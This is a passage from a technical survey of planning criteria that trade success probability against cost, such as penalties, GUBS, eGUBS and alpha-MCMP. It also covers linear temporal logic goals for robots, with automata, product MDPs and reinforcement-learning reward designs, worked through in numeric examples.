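### A theorem its author withdrew

Kolobov has withdrawn a theorem supporting the plausible idea that a very large penalty leads to the same choice as the lexicographic criterion. In their 2012 paper, Kolobov and colleagues claimed that every problem has a threshold above which the penalty has exactly the same optimal policies as iSSPUDE, their version of S3P. Kolobov's correction appears on the paper's publication page.

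The well-drilling example from the previous section shows what is wrong with it. Drilling at once and surveying first both find water with probability 1/3, at average costs of 4 and 10/3 over all runs. With a penalty for failure, the expected costs are

$$4 + \tfrac{2}{3}D \quad\text{for drilling at once,}\qquad \tfrac{10}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}D \quad\text{for surveying first.}$$

Both methods fail equally often, so the penalty D adds the same amount to each, and surveying first is cheaper by 2/3 for every D. Giving up immediately costs D, which is more than surveying first when D is above 10, so the company surveys first for any such penalty. S3P ignores the cost of failed runs and chooses to drill immediately, a choice that raising the penalty never produces.

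The correction refers readers to a weaker theorem in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kolobov, 2013). The theorem guarantees that each problem has a threshold above which every policy that is optimal under the penalty has the highest possible success probability, but it does not guarantee the lowest cost on successful runs. All policies with that success probability have the same expected penalty, so minimizing cost plus penalty among them means minimizing the average cost over all runs. This is the MCMP objective, so a large enough penalty reproduces MCMP instead of S3P.

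Kolobov knows of no principled way to choose a large enough D, though a good value is often easy to guess from the problem. The threshold in the break-even formula depends on how close the second-best success probability is to the best, which the designer usually doesn't know before solving the problem. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for any fixed D there are problems in which the penalty favors a policy with a lower success probability, so a value that worked on one problem may fail on the next.

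### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado wanted a trade-off between cost and success probability whose limits a designer can set without knowing the particular problem. Their criterion, Goals with Utility-Based Semantics (GUBS), gives each run the utility

$$U = u(C) + K_g \cdot [\text{the run reaches the goal}],$$

where C is the total cost of the run, u is a utility function that decreases with cost, and $K_g$ is a fixed bonus. The bracket is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

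The criterion rests on two axioms about individual runs:

- Any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that does not, whatever the two runs cost.
- Of two runs that reach the goal, the cheaper one is better.

Both hold if u is strictly decreasing, its values stay between $U_{min}$ and $U_{max}$, and $K_g$ is larger than $U_{max} - U_{min}$. A successful run then has a utility above $U_{min} + (U_{max} - U_{min}) = U_{max}$, which no failed run can exceed.

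An agent can satisfy the axioms without maximizing its success probability. A policy that fails slightly more often can still have the higher expected utility if its successful runs cost much less. However, the agent can give up only a limited amount of success probability. To derive this limit, let the utility of cost range from 0 to 1. A failed run incurs costs forever, so its utility is 0.

Compare a policy with success probability P to a riskier one with success probability P′. The worst case for the safer policy is that its successful runs are so expensive that they earn only the bonus, which gives an expected utility of $K_g P$. The best case for the riskier policy is that its successful runs cost almost nothing, which gives $(1 + K_g)P'$. The riskier policy can therefore win only if

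$$\frac{P'}{P} > \frac{K_g}{1 + K_g}.$$

With a bonus of $K_g = 1$ for reaching the goal, a policy that succeeds less than half the time is never preferred to one that is certain to succeed. In Freire and Delgado's example, one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. Any $K_g$ above 89 guarantees that the first is preferred, even if its cost rises to a million.

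In the factory example, the bound guarantees that the person gets the job if $K_g$ is at least 18, since 18/19 equals 0.90/0.95. If all costs were 1,000 times as high, the break-even penalty would rise from 7,700 to 7.7 million, but a bonus of 18 would still be enough. This is because the expected cost can grow without limit, while u is bounded, so no saving can be worth more than 1 unit of utility.

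The bound covers the worst case, so a smaller bonus may be enough. If a successful job costs 100 with the robot and 500 with the person, and a failed job costs only the penalty, we get the factory's expected costs. With the utility function $u(C) = e^{-0.001C}$, the robot's expected utility is then 0.90 × (0.905 + $K_g$) and the person's is 0.95 × (0.607 + $K_g$). The person is the better choice once $K_g$ exceeds about 4.8.

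### Why the agent has to remember its spending

Under GUBS, unlike under a fixed penalty, the best next action can depend on how much has already been spent, because the utility function is curved. With $u(C) = e^{-0.001C}$, spending 100 lowers the utility of a successful run by 0.095 if nothing has been spent yet, but by only 0.013 if 2,000 has. As spending grows, further savings matter less, while the bonus for success stays the same.

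Suppose the factory uses $K_g = 4$. The robot has the higher expected utility at the start, but the person does if earlier steps of the job have cost more than about 175. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot base the choice between them on past cost.

Freire and Delgado solve the problem by adding the accumulated cost C to the state. When costs are whole numbers, the solver copies each state for every value of C up to a chosen maximum. An action with cost c changes the running utility by u(C + c) − u(C), and reaching the goal adds $K_g$. Every action outside the goal has a positive cost, so the solver can start with the highest value of C and work backward to 0. The results are approximate because the solver must cut off C at the chosen maximum.

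Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, show how to avoid this error for an exponential utility function, $u(C) = e^{\lambda C}$ with negative λ. They call this version eGUBS. Suppose the agent is in state s, has spent C, and from then on follows a policy that depends only on the state. Its expected utility is

$$V(s, C) = e^{\lambda C}\,V_\lambda(s) + K_g\,P(s),$$

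where P(s) is the policy's success probability and $V_\lambda(s)$ is its expected utility of cost if the count restarted at s. As C grows, the first term shrinks toward 0 and the second stays the same. Beyond some accumulated cost $C_{max}$, the agent therefore maximizes its success probability and uses cost only to break ties. From that point on, the policy no longer depends on what the agent has spent, so a finite table can store the complete policy.

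To find $C_{max}$, the solver looks at every action that would improve the utility of cost but lower the success probability, compared with the policy that puts success first. For each one it computes

$$\frac{1}{|\lambda|}\,\ln\frac{\text{gain in utility of cost}}{K_g \times \text{loss of success probability}}$$

and takes the largest result. In the factory, the robot gains 0.238 in utility of cost and loses 0.05 in probability, so with $K_g = 4$ the result is 1,000 × ln(0.238/0.2), or about 175. This is the same switching point as before.

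The table can still be large, because it may need an entry for every combination of state and possible cost up to $C_{max}$. Freire and colleagues report that exact solutions need a lot of memory, and that simpler policies, which change at fewer cost levels, can save memory with a small loss in performance.

### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado compared GUBS with penalties and discounting on a river 100 rows long and 5 columns wide, including the banks. The agent starts on one bank just above a waterfall, which is a dead end, and must reach the other bank. In the water, the current carries the agent one row toward the waterfall with probability p, and otherwise the agent moves as intended. Walking up the bank before swimming lowers the risk of reaching the waterfall. The agent can also walk to a bridge, which guarantees a crossing but takes 201 moves. MAXPROB and the lexicographic criterion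 select the bridge however weak the current is.

The experiments used currents with p equal to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $K_g = 1$, the bound guarantees a success probability of at least 0.5, but the GUBS policies succeeded with probability above 0.96 in all three cases. Across the tested values of $K_g$, up to 30, the bridge was optimal only in the strongest current. In the other two, the agent could succeed with probability very close to 1 without it.

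In the two weaker currents, all three criteria offered similar combinations of success probability and average cost. In the strongest current, GUBS gave a lower success probability for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the shape of the utility function, $e^{-0.1C}$, and found that a flatter function reduced the gap. They call the agent's attitude risk-averse, but the 2019 paper classifies the same kind of function as risk-prone. The second label fits better, because an even chance of a cost of 0 or 20 has an expected utility of 0.57, against 0.37 for a certain cost of 10. An agent with this utility function will therefore gamble on its costs, which can raise its average cost.

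### Promising a share of the best probability

The bound for GUBS suggests a general way to compare criteria. For a number α between 0 and 1, a criterion has α-strong priority if, in every problem, it ranks one policy above another only when the first policy's success probability is at least α times the second's. The best policy under such a criterion achieves at least α times the highest possible success probability.

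Lexicographic criteria have this property with α = 1. Penalties and discounting have it only with α = 0, which promises nothing. GUBS can provide any value of α, according to Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*. To find the necessary bonus for an exponential utility, set the earlier bound to be at least α and solve for $K_g$:

$$\frac{K_g}{1+K_g} \ge \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K_g \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

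A designer needs a bonus of 19 to get at least 95% of the best success probability, and 999 to get at least 99.9%. For a utility function with a different range, the required bonuses are these numbers times $U_{max} - U_{min}$.

Crispino and colleagues use the example of someone who is at home at 11 a.m. and must be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours with probability 0.998, and doing nothing with probability 0. A lexicographic criterion always selects leaving now. With α = 0.998, GUBS may select either departure time, depending on the utility of cost, but it never selects doing nothing.

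The example also shows that when success is almost certain, a policy can meet the guarantee and still fail much more often than necessary. Leaving in two hours keeps 99.9% of the best success probability but doubles the probability of missing the flight. Setting α to 0.99 allows the success probability to fall from 0.999 to about 0.989, which makes failure about 11 times as likely. A designer who cares about the failure rate should choose α based on the failure rate it allows.

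### Setting the success probability directly

The α-MCMP criterion offers the same guarantee with a simpler calculation. It minimizes cost using the linear program for MCMP, but requires a success probability of $\alpha P^*(s_0)$ instead of $P^*(s_0)$. The resulting policy may randomize between actions, but it doesn't have to depend on accumulated cost.

Suppose action a costs 2 and always succeeds, while action b costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.95. If the required success probability is 0.98, the best policy selects a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. It succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98 and costs 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average. Another way to achieve 0.98 is to select a with probability 0.98 and give up otherwise, but this costs 1.96.

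In other problems, giving up at random gives the lowest expected cost. Suppose a costs 101, b costs 100, and the required probability of success is 0.95. Always choosing b costs 100, while choosing a with probability 0.95 and otherwise giving up costs 95.95 on average. α-MCMP therefore selects the second policy, even though the agent could succeed every time for about 5 more. Its policies never have a higher success probability than the designer requires. An agent that uses eGUBS with λ = −0.1 and $K_g = 20$, which also guarantees at least 95% of the best probability, always chooses a here.

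A designer may instead have a limit ε on the failure probability. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* minimizes the S3P or MCMP cost among all policies that respect such a limit. Since this is hard to solve exactly, the method replaces the failure probability with a discounted measure of the time spent outside the goal:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(\text{the agent is not at the goal at step } t).$$

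A run that never reaches the goal counts as 1, and one that arrives at step n counts as 1 − γⁿ. The measure is never below the true failure probability, so a policy that passes the test also meets the limit. A slow but reliable policy can fail the test if γ is too small. With γ = 0.999, a policy that always arrives at step 100 scores about 0.095, which exceeds a limit of 0.05. As with α-MCMP, the best policy may be randomized.

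### Discounting as a hidden penalty

Discounting also trades success probability against cost, but less transparently. In a dead end where every step costs 1, the discounted costs add up to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 works much like a dead-end penalty of 100, or 500 if every step costs 5. Discounting also gives later failures less weight, so with γ = 0.99, a failure 200 steps in the future counts only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

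Freire and Delgado prove that, with a suitable reward for reaching the goal, a γ close enough to 1 ranks the policy with the higher success probability first. As with the penalty, no single γ works for all problems.

### Using GUBS in learning and online planning

The methods so far assume that the solver knows the model and computes a complete policy before the agent acts. Researchers have also adapted GUBS to reinforcement learning, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. The learner keeps a separate estimate for every accumulated cost up to a chosen maximum. Because the outcome of an action doesn't depend on the cost accumulated so far, the learner can use each observed step to update the estimates for all accumulated costs at once. With unlimited experience, the estimates converge to the best values for the problem with that maximum, and the error caused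 by the maximum disappears as the maximum increases. A second version also learns an approximate model and uses it to choose the maximum automatically.

For planning during execution, Crispino and colleagues developed UCT-GUBS, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. In each situation the agent faces, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Simulate a run from the current state, choosing actions that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried.
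2. Score the run as u(total cost), plus $K_g$ if it reached the goal. The total includes what the agent had already spent.
3. Update the average score of each action used in the run, and repeat until time runs out.
4. Take the action with the best average score, observe the result and start again from the new state.

Crispino and colleagues tested it on three planning domains, including river and tireworld. It was faster than the exact algorithms on some problems, but they conclude that its usefulness depends on the problem and the application.

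Because the scores are estimates, the agent may fall short of the guaranteed share of the best success probability. In the airport example, the success probabilities differ by only 0.001. The search would need about 12,000 simulated runs of each departure time for this difference to be twice its standard error.

The table lists what the designer sets under each criterion and what the optimal policy then guarantees.

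| Criterion | Setting | Meaning | Guaranteed success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give-up penalty | D | Price of failing or giving up | The maximum, if D is above an unknown threshold that depends on the problem |
| Discounted cost | γ | Weight of a cost one step later | No guarantee that holds across problems for a fixed γ |
| GUBS | $K_g$ and u | Bonus for reaching the goal, and utility of cost | At least $K_g/(K_g + U_{max} - U_{min})$ times the maximum |
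| eGUBS | $K_g$ and λ | Bonus, and how quickly further costs stop mattering | At least $K_g/(1 + K_g)$ times the maximum |
| α-MCMP | α | Share of the maximum to keep | Exactly α times the maximum |
| Failure limit | ε | Highest acceptable failure probability | At least 1 − ε, if some policy can achieve it |

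## Goals written in temporal logic

Every criterion so far defines success as reaching a goal state. A security robot that must keep checking two rooms has no such state, because no single arrival completes its task. Designers can describe such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about what must happen over time. A program turns the rule into a set of goal states in a larger MDP, so the methods for computing reachability still apply. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011), an early robotics paper, uses full LTL because robots often have to repeat tasks such as surveillance.

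### Operators and four robot tasks

The designer labels each state with the basic facts that are true there, such as "in room a". A run of the agent then produces an infinite sequence of labels, and an LTL formula is either true or false of that sequence. Formulas combine labels using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
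- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Operators can be nested. GF a means that at every step a visit to a still lies ahead, so the robot visits a infinitely often. FG a means that from some step on, the robot is always in a. Four common robot tasks look like this:

| Task | Formula | Can a finite run prove it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
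|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a | F a | yes | no |
| Avoid c | G ¬c | no | yes |
| Reach a, then b | F(a ∧ F b) | yes | no |
| Patrol a and b forever | GF a ∧ GF b | no | no |

Real specifications combine these patterns. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests learning robots on tasks such as repeatedly visiting a blue and a green zone while never entering a yellow or magenta one. In *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm must move a cube back and forth between two positions forever without ever carrying it to either of two others.

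A formula may permit more than its designer intended. The formula F(a ∧ F b) lets the robot visit b first, as long as it returns to b after reaching a. The formula (¬b) U (a ∧ F b) forbids visiting b before a. A robot that parks in a forever satisfies GF a. Because GF a sets no deadline, a robot that doubles its time away after each visit also satisfies it. A designer who wants a visit at least every 50 steps has to write that limit into the formula.

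The properties in the last two columns of the table determine how complicated the computation is. A log of the robot's movements can prove that it has reached a. A log can also prove that the robot has broken the rule against visiting c, but not that it will always obey it. No log can confirm or rule out that the robot completes its patrol, because any finite record could continue with endless visits or with none.

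A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction whatever happens next. The formulas for reaching a and for reaching a and then b are both co-safe. Lacerda and colleagues use a simple sufficient test, which a formula passes if "not" applies only to labels and the only temporal operators are X, F and U.

*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older classification with four basic kinds of rules. A rule requires some property to hold for at least one finite beginning of the run (such as reaching a), for all of them (avoiding c), for infinitely many (visiting a infinitely often), or for all but finitely many (eventually staying in a). Every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of such rules using "and", "or" and "not".

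### From a formula to a set of goal states

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state according to the labels along the run.
2. Build the product MDP. Its states are pairs of an MDP state and an automaton state. When the agent moves to a new MDP state, the labels there determine the next automaton state.
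3. Find the accepting end components of the product.
4. Find a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching one of them.

*One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives a construction in which each automaton state stands for the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For "reach a, then b", this formula is F(a ∧ F b) at the start, F b once the robot has reached a, and "true" once it has then reached b. For a co-safe formula, the goal states are the pairs in which the remaining formula is "true", and step 3 is unnecessary.

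This does not work for GF a, because the remaining formula is still GF a after any number of visits to a. A Büchi automaton instead marks some states as accepting and accepts a run that passes through accepting states infinitely often. A robot that makes a thousand visits to a and then never returns violates GF a.

With Büchi acceptance, an end component of the product is accepting if it contains at least one accepting state. An agent that enters such a component can stay there and visit all its states infinitely often with probability 1. Under any policy, the agent eventually stays in some maximal end component forever with probability 1. If that component has no accepting state, the run violates the formula. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

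### Visit the lab forever and never enter the kitchen

Suppose a robot must visit a lab B infinitely often and never enter a kitchen C. The formula for this goal is GF B ∧ G ¬C. The building has four locations, and the robot starts in the hall.

| Location | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| hall | shortcut | lab with probability 0.9, kitchen with probability 0.1 |
| hall | detour | annex with probability 0.95, kitchen with probability 0.05 |
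| lab (B) | go back | hall |
| lab (B) | step out | annex |
| annex | return | lab |
| annex | wait | annex |
| kitchen (C) | leave | hall |

The automaton needs three states. Until the robot first enters the kitchen, the automaton is in *visited* when the robot is in the lab and in *waiting* when the robot is in the hall or annex. Once the robot enters the kitchen, the automaton stays in *failed*. Only *visited* is accepting.

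The robot can reach only seven of the 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Before any failure, it can be in (hall, waiting), (annex, waiting) or (lab, visited). If it slips into the kitchen, the pair becomes (kitchen, failed). The robot can leave the kitchen and keep moving around the building, but from then on it is always in one of the four *failed* pairs.

The product has two maximal end components. One consists of (lab, visited) and (annex, waiting), with the actions of stepping out, returning and waiting, and is accepting because it contains an accepting state. The other consists of the four *failed* pairs and has no accepting state. The pair (hall, waiting) is in neither, because both actions there may lead to the kitchen, after which the robot can never get back to *waiting*.

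The pairs in the accepting component have success probability 1 and the *failed* pairs have 0. For the start, this gives

$$P^* = \max(0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0,\ \ 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0) = 0.95.$$

The best policy takes the detour and then moves between the lab and the annex forever. A robot that returns to the hall after every visit must pass the kitchen each time. Even if it always takes the detour, it completes 20 rounds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and infinitely many with probability 0.

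The automaton is necessary because the four locations alone don't record whether the robot has ever been in the kitchen. In the original MDP, all four locations belong to a single end component. Without the rule about the kitchen, the robot can visit the lab infinitely often with probability 1.

### Automata that have to guess

The three-state automaton is deterministic, meaning the labels always determine its next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, the same labels may allow several next states, and the automaton accepts a run if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. The right choice may depend on what happens later, which the agent cannot know.

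*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but must guess the next symbol at each move. If fair coin flips produce the symbols, every run satisfies the specification, but the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0, so the product gives a success probability of 0 instead of 1. Such errors can only make the result too low, because every accepting run in the product satisfies the formula.

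Requiring a deterministic Büchi automaton would rule out some formulas. *LTL to Büchi Automata Translation* (2012) notes that none exists for FG a. Suppose one did. If the robot stays in a for long enough, the automaton must reach an accepting state, since staying in a forever would satisfy the formula. Now let the robot leave a for one step, return and stay until the automaton reaches an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The automaton accepts this run, even though the robot leaves a infinitely often.

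One of two common solutions is to use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a more complex acceptance condition based on pairs of state sets. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. An accepting end component must therefore avoid the first set of some pair and contain a state from the second.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton keeps the simpler Büchi condition but allows guesses only before the run reaches the part with the accepting states. For FG a, it has a waiting state and a committed state. And when it commits, it guesses that the robot will be in a from then on, so any later step outside a leads to permanent failure. In the product, committing is an extra action for the agent. The agent can wait to commit until it is in an end component where it can remain in a forever, so it doesn't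 have to predict the future.

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, for every finite MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. All deterministic automata have this property, as do the limit-deterministic automata that standard translations produce, but the automaton that guesses coin flips does not.

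### How large the automaton can get

Each automaton state in the construction by Esparza and colleagues is a logical combination of parts of the original formula. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n such parts true or false, and a combination is determined by which of these assignments make it true. The automaton can therefore have up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is 256 for n = 3 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. In the worst case, deterministic Rabin and limit-deterministic automata both require doubly exponential size. Unrestricted nondeterministic Büchi automata need only singly exponential size, but they may depend on guesses about the future.

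Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that the whole procedure takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula but only polynomial in the size of the MDP. No algorithm can avoid the double exponential in the worst case, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, according to *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013).

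Many useful formulas are far from the worst case, and a better translation can make their automata much smaller. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) considers the requirement that, infinitely often, *a* holds and *b* holds exactly *n* steps later. A deterministic automaton has to remember in which of the last *n* steps *a* held, which takes about 2ⁿ states. The paper's automaton follows a single occurrence of *a* and may drop it and start again at any time. For *n* = 10 it has 11 states, while the automaton from a leading translator still has 1,024 after the paper's general reduction method is applied. With an MDP of 100,000 states, the product has at most 1.1 million states using the smaller automaton and 102 million using the larger one.

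This construction works for any rule of the form GF φ with φ co-safe. For other rules, the general reduction can still shrink the automaton. For one communication protocol, it cut the number of states from 261 to 21.

### What to do inside an accepting end component

Every state in an accepting end component has success probability 1, so the computed values aren't enough to choose an action there. In the annex, waiting and returning to the lab both keep the value at 1, but a robot that always waits never gets back to the lab. The robot faced a similar tie in the two rooms with the hatch, but there it only had to make progress until it got out. Here it has to keep visiting accepting states forever.

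Choosing at random among the component's actions is enough, since the agent then visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1. A round-robin policy, which cycles through the available actions in each state, also works, but neither method takes cost into account. Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, instead minimize the long-run average cost per step while keeping the probability of violating the formula below a limit. They use two linked linear programs, one for reaching the accepting component and one for the behavior inside it.

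The policy may need memory. Suppose the robot patrols rooms a and b at opposite ends of a corridor. A deterministic policy that depends only on the robot's position always turns the same way in the middle, so it never reaches one of the rooms. In the product, the automaton state records which room the robot must visit next. The real robot's controller therefore runs the automaton alongside the policy and chooses each action based on both the location and the automaton state.

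### When the specification cannot be met with certainty

If the highest probability of satisfying a formula is between 0 and 1, the designer can accept the policy that achieves it. However, a single formula treats every violation as equally bad, and splitting it into separate objectives can reveal better compromises. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* studies a robot on a six-cell grid that should never enter a hazard and should visit a goal infinitely often. The robot can do both with probability at most 0.1. If the two requirements are treated separately and the robot must avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.7, it can visit the goal infinitely often with probability up to about 0.228. That figure includes runs that pass through the hazard on the way to the goal, and the policy that achieves it is randomized.

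For tasks that end, the designer can ask for as much of the task as possible to be completed. Lacerda and colleagues do this by making progress the second priority. They also describe earlier methods in which the planner can treat a required event as having occurred, with a penalty the designer sets for each event. When several rules conflict, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) gives each rule a reward and looks for the plan whose satisfied rules have the highest total reward. It does this without trying every subset of the rules, but it assumes that actions have no random outcomes.

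When a rule must hold forever, a tiny risk that keeps recurring reduces the probability of satisfying it to 0. Suppose that returning from the annex to the lab now leads to the kitchen with probability 0.001. The lab and the annex no longer form an end component, and the best success probability drops from 0.95 to 0. All policies are then tied, including one that drives straight into the kitchen. *Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control* (2016) gives a larger example, in which a robot moves at constant speed among obstacles. The product MDP has 366,015 states, and no policy satisfies the specification with positive probability.

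The designer can limit the time. Starting from the lab, the robot has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of completing 100 rounds through the annex without entering the kitchen. The designer can also let the robot continue after a violation and minimize how often violations occur, as Guo and Zavlanos do when no accepting end component exists. A robot that always uses the annex and takes the detour after each slip is in the kitchen about once every 1,900 steps, compared with once every 20 steps for one that returns to the hall after each visit to the lab and takes the shortcut. The robot must still be required to keep visiting the lab, because otherwise it could avoid the kitchen by waiting in the annex forever.

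*Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) ranks the robot's aims. If the robot can satisfy the formula, it must do so with at least a required probability. If the satisfaction probability is 0 under every policy, the robot minimizes its average violation per step. In both cases, reducing the average cost has the lowest priority. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) also minimizes a violation cost when the task is infeasible, but for a robot whose dynamics are unknown. It discounts later violations relative to earlier ones.

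## Rewards that teach an agent to satisfy a temporal-logic goal

A reinforcement learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. It tries actions, observes where they lead and learns to collect as much reward as possible, so the designer has to turn the formula into a reward. The designer can still build the automaton, because it depends only on the formula. The agent can update the automaton state from the labels it observes, which lets it learn in the product MDP without building it in advance.

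A reward is faithful to the formula if every policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Several early rewards were not faithful, mostly because of how they handled time.

### How discounting changes the goal

Most learning algorithms discount future rewards by a factor γ per step. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. One route takes 1 step and succeeds with probability 0.9, and another takes 20 steps and always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 and the long one 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the agent takes the short route and fails one time in ten. It prefers the long route only if γ¹⁹ > 0.9, which requires γ to be above about 0.9945.

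Setting γ to 0.999 would be enough here, but not if the safe route took 107 steps. A smaller risk also requires a higher γ: if the short route succeeded with probability 0.999, the agent would prefer the 20-step route only with γ above about 0.99995. As with discounted costs, no fixed γ works for every MDP, because for any γ below 1, some MDP has a safe route long enough, or a risk small enough, to make the agent choose wrongly. Finding a γ close enough to 1 for a particular MDP requires knowledge of the model that a learner lacks, which limits what the learner can guarantee.

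For tasks that never end, even a γ close to 1 may not help if the agent gets a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that always visits an accepting state every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, visits one at every step forever and otherwise never visits one. The first policy always satisfies the formula, but its average reward per step is 0.1, against 0.5 for the second. As γ approaches 1, the discounted sum ranks policies by this average, so the agent learns the second policy. Agents that maximize average reward directly therefore need a different translation of the formula, which is the subject of *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025).

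### Early rewards and why they failed

Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at such a reward in 2014, using deterministic Rabin automata. Their method treats each Rabin pair as a separate learning problem. It penalizes the agent for visiting the set that a run may visit only finitely often and rewards it for visiting the set that a run must visit infinitely often. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then one of the pairs leads the agent to such a policy, provided the penalty and γ are high enough.

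Hahn and colleagues disproved this with a 2 × 2 grid. A robot starts in one corner and can rest or go. Suppose that going takes it to either neighboring cell with probability 0.5. The robot must eventually stay in one of the two cells next to the start and never enter the opposite corner. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two cells. If the robot lands in the other, it goes again and is equally likely to return to the start or enter the forbidden corner. Its success probability x satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5x, so x = 2/3 under either pair.

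Limit-deterministic Büchi automata avoid this problem because they have no pairs to choose between. Hasanbeig and colleagues used them in logically constrained reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for reaching the automaton's accepting sets. If there are several sets, only those the agent has not yet visited in the current round count. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that, when the product has non-accepting components, the first reward of this kind may miss a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty. Later constructions keep the automaton but change the reward.

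### Ending the run by lottery

Hahn and colleagues (2018) turn the objective of making accepting transitions infinitely often into a reachability problem. After each accepting transition, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it does. Otherwise, the run continues. There is no other reward and no discounting. An agent that keeps making accepting transitions forever therefore eventually gets the reward with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are.

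An agent can win the lottery even if it enters only finitely many times, so the reward may overstate the success probability. For example, a robot might return to the hall after each visit to the lab and take the detour. It then enters the kitchen with probability 0.05 per round, so its true success probability is 0. Starting from the lab, its probability x of winning the lottery satisfies x = (1 − ζ) + 0.95ζx, which gives x ≈ 0.95 for ζ = 0.5, 0.17 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 for ζ = 0.9999.

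Hahn and colleagues prove that the error is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the agent settles in its final component. In this example f is 20, so the bound is 0.2 for ζ = 0.99. The lottery is faithful if, for every policy, this bound is smaller than the gap δ between the best success probability and the next best. With f = 20 and δ = 0.01, ζ has to be above 0.9995 to meet this condition. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works, because only such policies win with probability 1.

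On 21 test models, a model checker with full access to the transition probabilities confirmed the success probabilities that the agent had learned. In one model, the reward was faithful but still hard to learn from. The agent chooses between a chain that has many accepting transitions but ends in failure and a chain that has none until it reaches an accepting component at the end. In theory, any ζ makes the second chain the better choice. But with ζ = 0.5, an agent that makes 20 accepting transitions before failing still earns the reward with probability 0.999999, which is impossible to distinguish from 1 in a realistic number of trials. For low values of ζ, the agent rated both chains equally after 20,000 episodes and chose between them at random, so it satisfied the formula only half the time.

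The lottery has two other weaknesses. With ζ = 0.99, the agent makes 100 accepting transitions on average before it gets any reward. Without discounting, the Bellman equation can have false solutions, as it did for the two rooms with the hatch. Bozkurt and colleagues note that Q-learning can never lower its estimates if they all start at 1.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues reward the agent at every accepting visit and use two discount factors. In an accepting state, the reward is $1-\gamma_B$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_B$. In any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ. If an agent visits an accepting state every n steps forever, its total discounted reward, counted from one of these visits, is

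$$V = (1-\gamma_B) + \gamma_B\,\gamma^{\,n-1}\,V = \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{\,n-1}}.$$

Since the agent satisfies the formula, V should be 1 for every n. If γ and $\gamma_B$ are both 0.99, V is 1 for n = 1 but only 0.025 for n = 50. The agent would then prefer a 5% chance of staying in an accepting state forever to a reliable patrol with 50-step rounds. Keeping $\gamma_B$ at 0.99 and raising γ to 0.9999 increases V for the patrol to 0.67, and raising γ to 0.999999 increases it to 0.995.

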